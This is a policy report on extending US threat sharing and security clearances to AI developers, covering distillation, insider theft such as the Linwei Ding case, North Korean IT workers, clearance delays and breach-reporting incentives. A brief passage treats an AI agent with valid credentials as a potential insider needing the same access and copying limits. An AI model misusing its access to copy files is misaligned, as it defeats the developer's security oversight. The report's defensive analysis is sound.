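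The most encouraging sign came in November, but it is hard to interpret because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers took effect on the 19th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that both pressures threatened Chinese developers' plans. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected that month, was late. However, Reuters' sources attributed the delays they predicted mainly to the chip rule. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

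Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the two measures affect different stages of training. Copied answers mostly help a company refine a model it has already trained, whereas the first and largest training run needs huge numbers of chips. He therefore expected action against distillation to affect the releases between flagship models first. If he is right, slower updates to existing Chinese models would be better evidence that the crackdown works than a delayed flagship.

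### Whether resellers and cloud providers would help

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have good reason to find distillers, because the copies compete with their own models. They also lose money on some distillers who use flat-rate subscriptions. The agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, and such heavy use can cost the developer more than the customer pays. Developers may be more tempted to keep a distiller who pays for each request, because the revenue comes now, while the harm from a better competitor comes later and falls on the whole industry.

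Cloud providers have mixed incentives to help. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and belong to the Forum, so the channel already reaches some of the companies through which distillers buy access. They depend on good relations with developers and the government, and would probably investigate a suspicious account if someone reported it to them. They have less reason to look for such accounts themselves, because a customer who buys steadily around the clock brings in a lot of revenue.

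Aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through a single service, are probably the weakest link. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some automatically hide details about their users, and distillers exploit this. Legitimate customers may want that privacy too. An aggregator earns money on each request and doesn't own the models that a distiller copies, so it bears the cost of checking customers while the developers get most of the benefit. The gray-market resellers that the agencies call "transfer stations" are worse because they sell ways around the developers' restrictions, so they belong on the list of things to watch for rather than among the recipients of warnings.

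Aggregators are also outside the contractor model unless they hold a defense contract. The agencies avoided that problem in September by publishing their advice with a marking that lets anyone share it, so an aggregator could read it without a contract or clearance. The six Chinese companies could also read it and learn which habits to change. Publicity can do less harm to general warning signs than to a current list of suspect accounts, which has to stay in a private channel to be useful.

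Developers have some leverage of their own, because an aggregator has nothing to sell without their models. They could supply only aggregators that verify their customers and respond to warnings. A single developer that insisted on this might lose business to competitors with looser terms. If several developers agreed on the terms, they would raise the antitrust question that Meserole asked the government to answer.

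## What can threat sharing do about insiders?

Threat indicators identify outsiders by the servers they rent, the malware they plant and the unusual places they log in from. An insider leaves few such traces. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer opens a design document during working hours, at her own desk, on a company laptop, after passing every login check. She may be doing her job or copying the document for a rival. Either way, the developer would find no match if it compared her session with every domain, address and file fingerprint that NSA has collected.

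If anything gives an insider away, it is probably her own conduct, such as taking a second job, showing a sudden interest in files outside her project or buying a one-way plane ticket. The developer can see some of this, but the rest may be known only to a foreign start-up, an airline or an intelligence agency. This information about people is worth sharing, but the contractor model's indicator feeds don't carry it.

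### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

The best-documented insider theft from a frontier AI developer is the case of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently, and his job gave him authorized access to confidential material about Google's supercomputing data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine to train and run models. The trade secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

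| Date | What Ding did, according to prosecutors | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 files | Logged his network activity but did not notice the theft |
| From June 2022 | Discussed becoming technology chief of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up | Nothing, because he never told the company |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own start-up, Zhisuan, in Shanghai | Nothing, for the same reason |
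| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second account, from China | Detected the upload and questioned him |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies | Left his network access in place |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned by email | Cut off his access three days later |

Google's precautions were reasonable by ordinary standards. It monitored some outgoing transfers and limited network access for staff traveling in China. An alarm went off if an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge while he was away, and on three days in December the door records showed him at work in the United States when he was in China.

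On or about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as the head of Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, 19 months after they began. The evidence had been in Google's own logs, but none of its automatic checks had exposed the uploads, and the company had no reason to look that far back until it received this outside information about him.

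In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, after prosecutors described more than 2,000 stolen pages at trial. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The Justice Department was appealing as of October, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

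On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, well above the standard range for the offense, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 for Google's losses and a fine, which Mint reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, as $2,500.

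Chhabria dropped the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. If Ding was mainly an engineer who wanted to start a company, there may have been no foreign spy directing him, and so no communications between them for an intelligence agency to intercept. Foreign intelligence is the government's strongest advantage over private security firms, but it helps least against insiders who steal for themselves.

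A tip from someone in China's start-up world might have exposed Ding, though late. Rongshu's chief executive told investors on 17 April 2023 that Ding was the firm's technology chief. Ding had by then been uploading files for almost 11 months. If Google had learned of this that day, it could have found the uploads eight months sooner than it did, and Ding would have had less time to use the files. He downloaded them to his own computer in December, less than two weeks before he resigned and after he had signed the statement that he no longer had any.

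### Engineers who change employers

Staff also move between American developers, with no foreign government involved. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer named Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, and said it found the copying later in a review of security logs. The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but she let xAI file a new version. At that point no court had found that Li or OpenAI stole anything.

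Developers could hardly warn one another about such people through a threat-sharing channel. A company that had just lost an employee would be warning the competitor that hired him, and both would have reasons to distort the facts. California law lets most workers leave for a competitor. In 2010 the Justice Department took action against Google, Apple and several other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and antitrust lawyers might see a shared list of suspect engineers as another such agreement.

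### Workers hired under false identities

Shared warnings are much more useful when the insider has lied about who he is. North Korea has thousands of IT workers, some abroad and some at home, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Most of them want the wages, which go largely to the government, but some also steal data. An accomplice in the United States often receives the employer's laptop and keeps it running, so the worker can control it from overseas and appear to be in the country. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

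These workers reuse the same résumé for many job applications, much as APT1's hackers reused servers, and a single house can receive laptops from dozens of employers. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, according to the Justice Department, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. An employer that catches one worker can share the delivery address, photograph, bank account and remote-control software. Other employers can then search their own records, and a matching delivery address is strong evidence.

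In 2024, KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognize phishing, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the worker had used a real American's stolen identity. Soon after the new laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software, and KnowBe4's security team isolated it the same evening. The company then published an account of the incident, including the signs it had missed, so other employers could learn from it without a contract or clearance.

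A company's defense work doesn't keep these workers out. In June 2025 prosecutors alleged that one of them had accessed export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. AI developers may be better placed than contractors to spot them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to pass job interviews and then do the work, so it could notice them among its customers before another company received their job applications.

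Someone using a false identity is unlikely to get hired by posing as a well-known researcher, because other researchers know that person. They are more likely to get in as a remote engineer or through an outside vendor's staff, whom the developer may never meet. Ding used his real name and had a real employment history, so a shared list of false identities would not have included him.

### Controls that work without knowing who the thief is

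Warnings will often come late or not at all, so most of the protection has to come from the developer's own rules about what any one person can do.

Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal something. Google says it limited the material Ding took to employees whose duties required it. His lawyers argued at trial that many of the documents were open to a wide circle of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Both claims could be true, because even a restricted group can be large at a company of Google's size. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a policy under which staff could discuss a sensitive project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been let into it. Some researchers dislike such rules because they make it harder to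 learn from other teams.

Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights goes further. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights if given the chance, and that such employees don't know or recruit one another.

| People who can reach the weights | Chance that at least one would steal them | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

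The right-hand column applies if a theft takes two willing people, and it makes the two-person rule look very strong. In practice, the second person may approve a request as a favor or out of habit. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge did it as a favor, and nothing in the indictment suggests the colleague knew about the theft. The rule also protects only material that people need approval to copy. Hundreds of researchers read training code and internal papers every day, and a developer that required a second person's approval each time would get very little research done.

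Logging can reveal bulk copying, but it works best for large files. Ding's uploads averaged about three files a day over nearly a year, although they probably came in batches. An alarm sensitive enough to catch three files would also flag many other engineers. Copying a terabyte of weights is much easier to detect, especially if only a few of the developer's machines allow it.

Developers could automatically search an employee's full log history whenever that person resigns or breaks a data rule. Google questioned Ding on 8 December and got a signed promise from him. A full search of his history that day would have found his earlier uploads three weeks sooner, before he moved the files to his own computer. Telling staff about these searches in advance would also discourage some of them from taking data.

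Public information about who uses these controls comes almost entirely from the developers. Anthropic lists two-person approval and central monitoring among the protections for its weights, and RAND's benchmarks for the higher Security Levels include similar measures. But Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, while RAND's SL3 is supposed to hold against insiders. The exclusion is also broader than the word "sophisticated" suggests. When Anthropic widened it in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that the excluded group includes employees with access to the systems that process the weights, who are the people best able to steal them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the gap, since other developers may have the same one without disclosing it.

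An AI agent that works inside a developer's systems also has valid credentials and normal reasons to open files, so the same limits on access, approval and copying should apply to it.

### What cleared contractors have to do

The Pentagon's 72-hour reporting rule applies to insiders as well as hackers, since its definition of a compromise includes copying information to unauthorized media. But the rule takes effect after the loss. Companies with classified contracts have a further duty to look for insiders in advance, under 32 CFR Part 117, the rulebook for protecting classified information in industry. It requires a cleared contractor to:

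- appoint a senior official, a US citizen with a clearance, to run an insider-threat program
- gather information from across the company, such as personnel, security and computer records, that may point to an insider, and report it to the government
- train cleared employees to recognize warning signs, before they first see classified material and every year afterwards
- monitor what users do on classified computer systems

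The second duty addresses the failure at Google, where nobody put the records together until the company learned of Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing. It requires no knowledge of foreign spies, and a developer could adopt the idea now for all its staff, with or without clearances. Adopting Part 117 would do less, because its monitoring duty covers only classified systems. A developer with a small cleared team serving the Pentagon would have to monitor that team, but it could set its own rules for the engineers who handle the commercial weights.

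Cleared firms still lose secrets to their own employees. Peter Williams, an executive at L3Harris, a large defense contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of trade secret theft, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He ran a unit that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies, and prosecutors said he sold at least eight components over about three years. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero and its owner over the stolen secrets, the first use of a 2023 law against trade secret theft, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Few insider programs are designed to catch a unit's head, who knows how the programs work.

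Chenguang Gong's case looks more like Ding's. The Justice Department said Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area research company that had developed technology for detecting missile launches and protecting fighter planes from heat-seeking missiles. A judge sentenced him to 46 months, almost four times Ding's sentence. Gong's case is a weaker test of Part 117 than Williams', because a company can do sensitive government research without holding a classified contract. Outsiders can't tell from either case how many thefts the programs have prevented, and nobody publishes that number.

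### What the government could tell a developer

The government could most easily share how recruiters approach their targets. In June 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI seized 13 websites that Chinese agents had allegedly used to offer fake consulting jobs to current and former government and military staff. The recruiters used invented identities and AI-generated photographs, according to Outlook India's *US Indicts Chinese Woman Accused Of Gathering Intelligence For Beijing*. Their targets were not AI researchers, but a paid request for "expert advice" would work at least as well on an AI researcher, since consulting on the side is common in the field. A warning about these methods would not need to name any employee or reveal secrets, so it could go to every developer at once.

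The contractor system already has a channel for reporting these approaches, separate from the exchange of technical indicators. Cleared firms must report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger who asks too many questions at a trade show, to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which then tells industry what foreign collectors are asking about. If AI developers reported such contacts too, the government might notice one recruiter approaching employees at several companies. This seems the easiest part of the contractor model to extend to AI developers.

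The government can also name companies publicly. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. A developer can check whether an employee has ties to any of them, but a listing isn't proof. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, whereas prosecutors alleged that Ding had signed seven percent of Zhisuan over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for money.

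The most useful warning would name a specific person, but such warnings are the hardest to get. The FBI sometimes gives a "defensive briefing" to people whom foreign spies may be targeting. It reportedly gave none to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded about a year earlier that a businesswoman close to him was passing information to Beijing. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by suspected Chinese spy*, warning him could have revealed that she was under surveillance.

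The accusation has since softened. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* reported in December that intelligence agencies believe the woman had contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, but have no indication that she passed on anything of significant value. Huang told lawmakers that he hadn't believed she was a spy, and no one has accused him of a crime. If the head of one of the world's most valuable companies got no warning in a year, an AI developer shouldn't expect a prompt warning about a mid-level engineer, particularly while the FBI is still building a case.

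The law also limits what agencies can share about individuals. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may disclose from their files about US citizens and permanent residents, though it has exceptions. NSA normally removes the names of such people from its intelligence reports unless the reader needs the name to understand the report. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so both protections applied to him during the thefts. An agency that had picked up his name would have needed an exception to disclose it, and would more likely have sent the matter to the FBI than to Google.

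Federal law also forbids employers to treat staff worse because of where they or their families come from. A vague warning that "China is recruiting AI engineers" could lead a nervous company to watch its Chinese-born staff more closely, which would be illegal and would miss most kinds of thief. Even specific suspicions can be wrong. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2021 with hiding ties to China and dropped the case a year later.

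A developer that did receive a name couldn't fairly dismiss that person based on a tip from an agency that refused to show its evidence. It could search the person's access history, as Google eventually did with Ding's, and keep the matter confidential if the search found nothing. A company that hasn't kept a year or two of access records couldn't do this, so it would have no way to use the government's warning.

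## Can developers with international staff receive classified warnings?

A company can act on a warning about an outside hacker without accusing any of its employees. But if the warning is classified, federal rules limit who at the company can read it, and many of the people who run an AI developer's systems may not qualify.

### What a company needs before it can read one

The company needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), and it can't apply without a sponsor, which must be a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the sponsor has to show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract. Wanting to know about Chinese hackers doesn't meet that requirement. The public text of Trump's memorandum creates no other route, so a developer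 without classified work would depend on an agency giving it a classified contract.

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit an ownership chart, a form on foreign interests and a list of key managers. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, DCSA returns 67% of these packages as incomplete.

According to DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025), a company seeking a facility clearance must be organized and located in the United States, have key managers who are eligible for clearances, and not be under foreign influence to a degree that conflicts with the national interest. AI developers have foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese group, owns more than a tenth of OpenAI, and Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

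Such foreign ownership stakes don't rule out a clearance. DCSA can require arrangements that keep a foreign owner away from classified work, and the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems has operated under such an arrangement for years. The paperwork may be the bigger burden. One question on the foreign-interests form covers agreements with foreign persons, and industry representatives complained in March that answering it takes months of internal coordination, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees the federal classification system. A developer with business customers in dozens of countries would have many agreements to review.

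Some companies set up a subsidiary that does only US government work, as Cooley's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes. This keeps foreign investors and managers away from classified contracts, but it works poorly for threat warnings. The subsidiary would receive the warning while the parent company held the model weights, and the subsidiary's staff couldn't share the warning with uncleared colleagues at the parent.

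Each person who reads the warning also needs a clearance, a reason to know its contents and, normally, US citizenship. DCSA can give a noncitizen with rare skills a limited authorization that goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information. A classified warning about foreign hackers is usually intelligence information, so this exception would rarely help.

### How long clearance takes

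DCSA gave its latest figures for contractor staff to the same advisory committee, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, published them. The table adds figures from two other official documents.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Secret clearance for one person | 197 days on average |
| Top Secret clearance for one person | 243 days on average |
| Accepting someone who already has a clearance, within the Pentagon | About 2 days |
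| Accreditation of a secure facility, where there is a backlog | 12 to 18 months |
| Facility clearance for the company | No published figure |

The 2-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The 12-to-18-month figure is an industry estimate that ISOO recorded. In its slides, industry attributes the delay to a backlog at a single accrediting organization.

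If a developer had applied for staff clearances on 5 June, the day Trump signed the memorandum, a Secret clearance would have come through on 19 December and a Top Secret clearance on 3 February 2027, assuming average processing times. Both dates are after the October deadline for setting up the partnerships.

It is hard to say whether the wait for a clearance is getting longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in March, but those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, and DCSA now reports an average for all of them. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer each year from 2022 to 2025. Investigations have since become much faster. The decision that follows is now the slowest part, taking 126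 of the 243 days for Top Secret.

Access to intelligence from intercepted messages usually requires another approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. Industry representatives told the committee that their efforts to speed up this step had stalled for more than a year, although an Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time by 60 to 80%.

A developer that needs classified warnings quickly could hire people who already have clearances, such as former NSA staff. It could also use facilities that others have built. A pilot program lets small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own, and a separate federal program gives some state, local and private-sector people access to classified information without a defense contract. According to ISOO's *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes*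 (2026), about 87 fusion centers, the offices where federal and local officials share intelligence, have rooms for Secret material. A developer's security chief could read a warning in one of them.

This seems the most practical route for a developer with no classified contract, but it can be slow. Officials at the July meeting described a police officer on a child exploitation task force who had waited eight months for a clearance.

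### Where AI researchers come from, and whether they are citizens

None of the leading developers appears to publish how many of its researchers are US citizens. The best available figures measure other things.

| Group | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 who worked at US institutions | Country of first degree | 38% China, 37% United States |
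| Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the US in 2021 | Country of birth | More than half foreign-born |
| 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team in 2025 | Origin, according to a leaked list | Half from China, about three-quarters first-generation immigrants |

The conference figures come from MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, and cover universities as well as companies. The National Science Board published the figure on birthplace. The investor Deedy Das posted the Meta list and said it came from an anonymous employee. That makes it the weakest of the three sources, but it is the only one about a single developer.

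These figures don't measure citizenship. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing may have been an American for years, and one born in Ohio may have studied in Toronto. But someone who arrives for a doctorate at 22 may spend five or six years on a student visa and several more on a work visa, then normally has to hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship. Many researchers in their early thirties would still be waiting, particularly those from China and India, who face the longest queues for green cards. A large minority of the researchers at American developers, and a majority on some teams, probably couldn't get a normal clearance today.

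Some of the work also takes place abroad. Google DeepMind, which leads development of Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have researchers in London and Zurich. British citizens can hold British clearances, and the two governments share a great deal of intelligence, so a warning could reach DeepMind through British officials if the American agency that wrote it had approved its release to Britain. The warning couldn't go through the Pentagon's sharing program, which limits the information to US citizens and to systems in the United States.

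### A warning that reaches three people

In an invented example, NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking group discusses a flaw in the remote-management software of one brand of server. The group plans to use it within weeks to enter a developer's training cluster, the thousands of linked machines on which it trains models. The developer has three security staff with Top Secret clearances. They drive to a secure room, leave their phones outside and read the report.

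The engineer who runs the cluster and can close the security hole is Canadian. To close it, she has to take the management network offline and check every server, which means stopping a training run for a day. If the cluster has 50,000 AI chips and each would rent for $2 an hour, the pause costs $2.4 million.

The three can't tell her why they want this, because they can't share the report, describe the hacking group or confirm that a report exists. She might trust them once if they ask, but she has deadlines, and her manager will want a reason for losing $2.4 million. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the pause is worth it whenever it lowers the chance of theft by more than about half a percentage point. The three know enough to judge whether it would, but the people who have to approve the pause lack that information.

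The security staff might try to do the work themselves, but they know the cluster less well than she does, and a badly handled shutdown could corrupt the training run. They could also disguise the request as routine maintenance, but then she might ask to postpone it for a week.

### What a tear line solves

A tear line, the part of an intelligence report written at a lower classification, is meant for recipients who can't see the full report, such as some of a developer's international staff. NSA could write the same warning in three versions.

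| Version | What it contains | Who can read it at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | The hacking group, its plan, the target, the timing, the flaw and the intercepted messages | The three security staff |
| Secret | A state group has a flaw in this brand's remote-management software and is interested in AI developers | Anyone with a Secret clearance and a need to know |
| Unclassified | Take remote management of these servers offline and look for logins from outside the company | The engineer, if the terms of sharing allow it |

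The unclassified version gives the engineer nearly everything she needs to fix the vulnerability. It leaves out that her company is the target, that the attack is weeks away, and how sure NSA is, so she has little reason to stop a training run today instead of waiting for the next scheduled break. It also omits what the group does after it gets in, which she would want to know if she found a strange login.

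Removing the secrets takes time as well, because the agency that collected the intelligence has to approve the wording. More specific advice reveals more about that intelligence. If only a few companies use that brand of server, and all of them take remote management offline in the same week, the hackers may realize that someone has been reading their messages. To avoid this, NSA might prefer vaguer advice about securing server management, which the developer has probably already received from its own vendors.

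Citizenship is still an issue when a warning comes as an unclassified tear line. If the tear line arrives through the Pentagon's program for contractors, the Canadian engineer can't see it without the government's agreement, so the developer would need that agreement or a different channel. The government can write for a wider audience, as it did in September with its advice on distillation.

A developer could prepare for warnings that its cleared staff can't explain to its engineers. Its executives might agree in advance that when the cleared staff declare the highest level of alert, the engineers will take certain steps immediately and leave questions for later. The cleared staff would have to use the alert sparingly, and someone senior with a clearance would have to check afterwards that they had used it properly. The engineers would not have to decide each time whether to trust the alert,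 because the chief executive would already have accepted the consequences of acting on it.

### Clearing a small core

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a center where the government and AI companies would share classified threat information. She expects the cleared population at the companies to stay small and limited to US citizens. She writes that spreading sensitive information widely through frontier developers, especially where noncitizens work, "is not realistic or appropriate". She would instead clear a core of experts, brief others once on particular secrets, and rely on tear lines and on lowering the classification of reports as they age.

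Her main concern is intelligence about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a leaked detail could help someone build one. Sharing a hacking group's server address is much less dangerous, so her conclusion is strongest for the most sensitive reports and weaker for ordinary threat indicators, many of which officials could declassify.

Contractors already do something close to what she describes. They clear the people a classified contract requires, and the machinists and office staff work from unclassified instructions. But contractors have a much larger pool to draw on. DCSA says it continuously checks the records of roughly 984,000 people in industry. Export rules also restrict unclassified military technical data to citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, unless the government issues a license. As a result, even uncleared engineers at missile makers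 are rarely on temporary visas.

A small core of cleared staff can work at an AI developer if it includes engineers as well as security staff. Suppose four of the engineers who can change the training cluster are on call at any time, and half of all the engineers with that access are citizens. If the company assigned shifts without regard to citizenship, at least one of the four would be a citizen about 94% of the time. Clearing five or six engineers, and making sure one is always on duty, would close most of the gap in the example above. The company would have to keep clearing replacements. If an engineer stays two years and her Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, a third of her time there will have passed before she can read classified warnings.

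### What vetting could find

The White House also offered willing companies help with "personnel vetting" but did not say what form that help would take. It could be advice on screening, a check of names against government records, or something close to a clearance investigation. Any of these could apply to noncitizens, who make up much of the staff excluded from clearances.

A check against government records would be good at catching people who lie about who they are, like the North Korean IT workers. It might also turn up an undisclosed job with a foreign military institute, or large debts that would make someone easier to bribe. It would be less useful for checking a researcher's life abroad, because American investigators can't easily confirm a degree or an employer in a country whose government doesn't cooperate.

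Clearance vetting would also miss people who haven't done anything yet. Linwei Ding had been at Google for about three years before the thefts began. The government now checks many records continuously after it clears someone, which improves the odds of catching such people later, but these checks are unlikely to reveal a start-up in Shanghai.

The director of the office that hears contractors' clearance appeals told the advisory committee in March that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. If a developer with 2,000 staff vetted everyone and turned away 2%, it would lose 40 people. If one employee in a thousand would steal, as assumed earlier, the 2,000 would include two thieves, so at least 38 of the 40 would be innocent. The real numbers could be better or worse, since contractors mostly put forward people they expect to pass. Vetting may also deter some thieves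 from applying, which no count includes.

### The dispute over stricter screening

Arnold would go further. He compares laboratories working on the most dangerous models to private nuclear facilities and wants their staff to be subject to federal vetting and clearance, continuous security training and insider-threat programs. He would also treat such models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. His argument has some force. If a model could give a government a lasting military advantage, ordinary commercial hiring checks seem inadequate, and a rule for all laboratories would keep a careful one from losing staff to less careful competitors.

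But under the present clearance rules, his proposal would shut most noncitizens out of the most important work. The nuclear comparison also supports both sides. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists born abroad, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen for most of it. Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, had been vetted by British officials. Theodore Hall, who also spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, was born in New York.

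Losing talent can also harm security. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech whom it suspected of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and helped build its missile program. More recently, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities after a federal campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Many who consider leaving may still stay. The Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers seem willing to tolerate a good deal, but nobody has tested whether they would stay if they lost access to their own projects.

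The law limits how far a developer could go by itself in restricting jobs by citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to hire or fire based on citizenship status when the person is a citizen, a refugee, someone granted asylum or, in many cases, a permanent resident. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the distinction. A job that needs a clearance under a classified contract falls under this exception. A voluntary partnership under Trump's memorandum probably doesn't, because it requires nothing of the company.

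People on temporary work visas don't have that protection, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still protects them from national-origin discrimination. A developer that denied Chinese engineers access to the weights but gave it to French engineers on the same visa would risk a lawsuit.

Companies trying to comply with security rules have faced discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks discriminated against noncitizens. The same year, the department sued SpaceX for refusing to consider refugees and people granted asylum for jobs, a practice the company had justified by citing export law. The department dropped that case in 2025 after the change of administration, so enforcement varies with politics, but the law against such discrimination hasn't changed.

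A developer would be safer choosing whom to vet by what they can access and applying the same checks to all of them. If 20 people can copy the weights, it could ask the government to help check those 20, regardless of nationality, which would take little time and lose little goodwill. This would be much harder with algorithmic secrets, because most of the research staff can access them.

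## Would commercial AI developers join and report their breaches?

A developer could accept unclassified government warnings without giving up much. Reporting its own breaches is a bigger step, because the officials who receive the reports may also be its customers, regulators or opponents in court.

### What a breach report costs each kind of company

Many defense contractors get most of their income from the Pentagon. It can write the 72-hour reporting rule into their contracts, and a contractor that hides a break-in puts that income at risk. Some large contractors, such as Boeing, also sell to airlines and other private customers, but the Pentagon is still too big a customer for them to offend.

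An AI developer has less Pentagon business to lose than a defense contractor does, but more to lose elsewhere. Laurie Harris and Clare Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about $20 billion, 100 times the maximum value of the 2025 contract.

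News of a breach can also scare off customers. Businesses put their own documents and code through these models, so even a break-in that reached only research files would make them wonder whether their data was safe. A theft discovered just before a share sale can create a further problem, because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits something important. The developer must either tell buyers about the theft just as they decide whether to invest or risk a lawsuit.

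Hiding a breach can cost a developer more than reporting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose hackers steal some of a $2 trillion developer's training code. If the news gets out, the developer's shares fall 2%, or $40 billion, or 3%, or $60 billion, if it also comes out that the company hid the theft. The chance of the news getting out is 40% if the company reports the theft to the government, because more people then know, and 30% if it says nothing. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of $16 billion, slightly less than the $18 billion for silence. If the chance of the news getting out under silence were only 20%, silence would have an expected cost of $12 billion and look like the better choice. A government that wants more reports could keep them secret to make leaks less likely, or penalize concealment to make it more expensive.

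Current laws require AI developers to report only some breaches. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives public companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after they themselves judge it material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They can delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, so a developer that wants more time has a reason to approach the government first. State breach laws mostly cover personal data, which stolen training code wouldn't usually contain. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury.

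### The 2015 law that protects sharing

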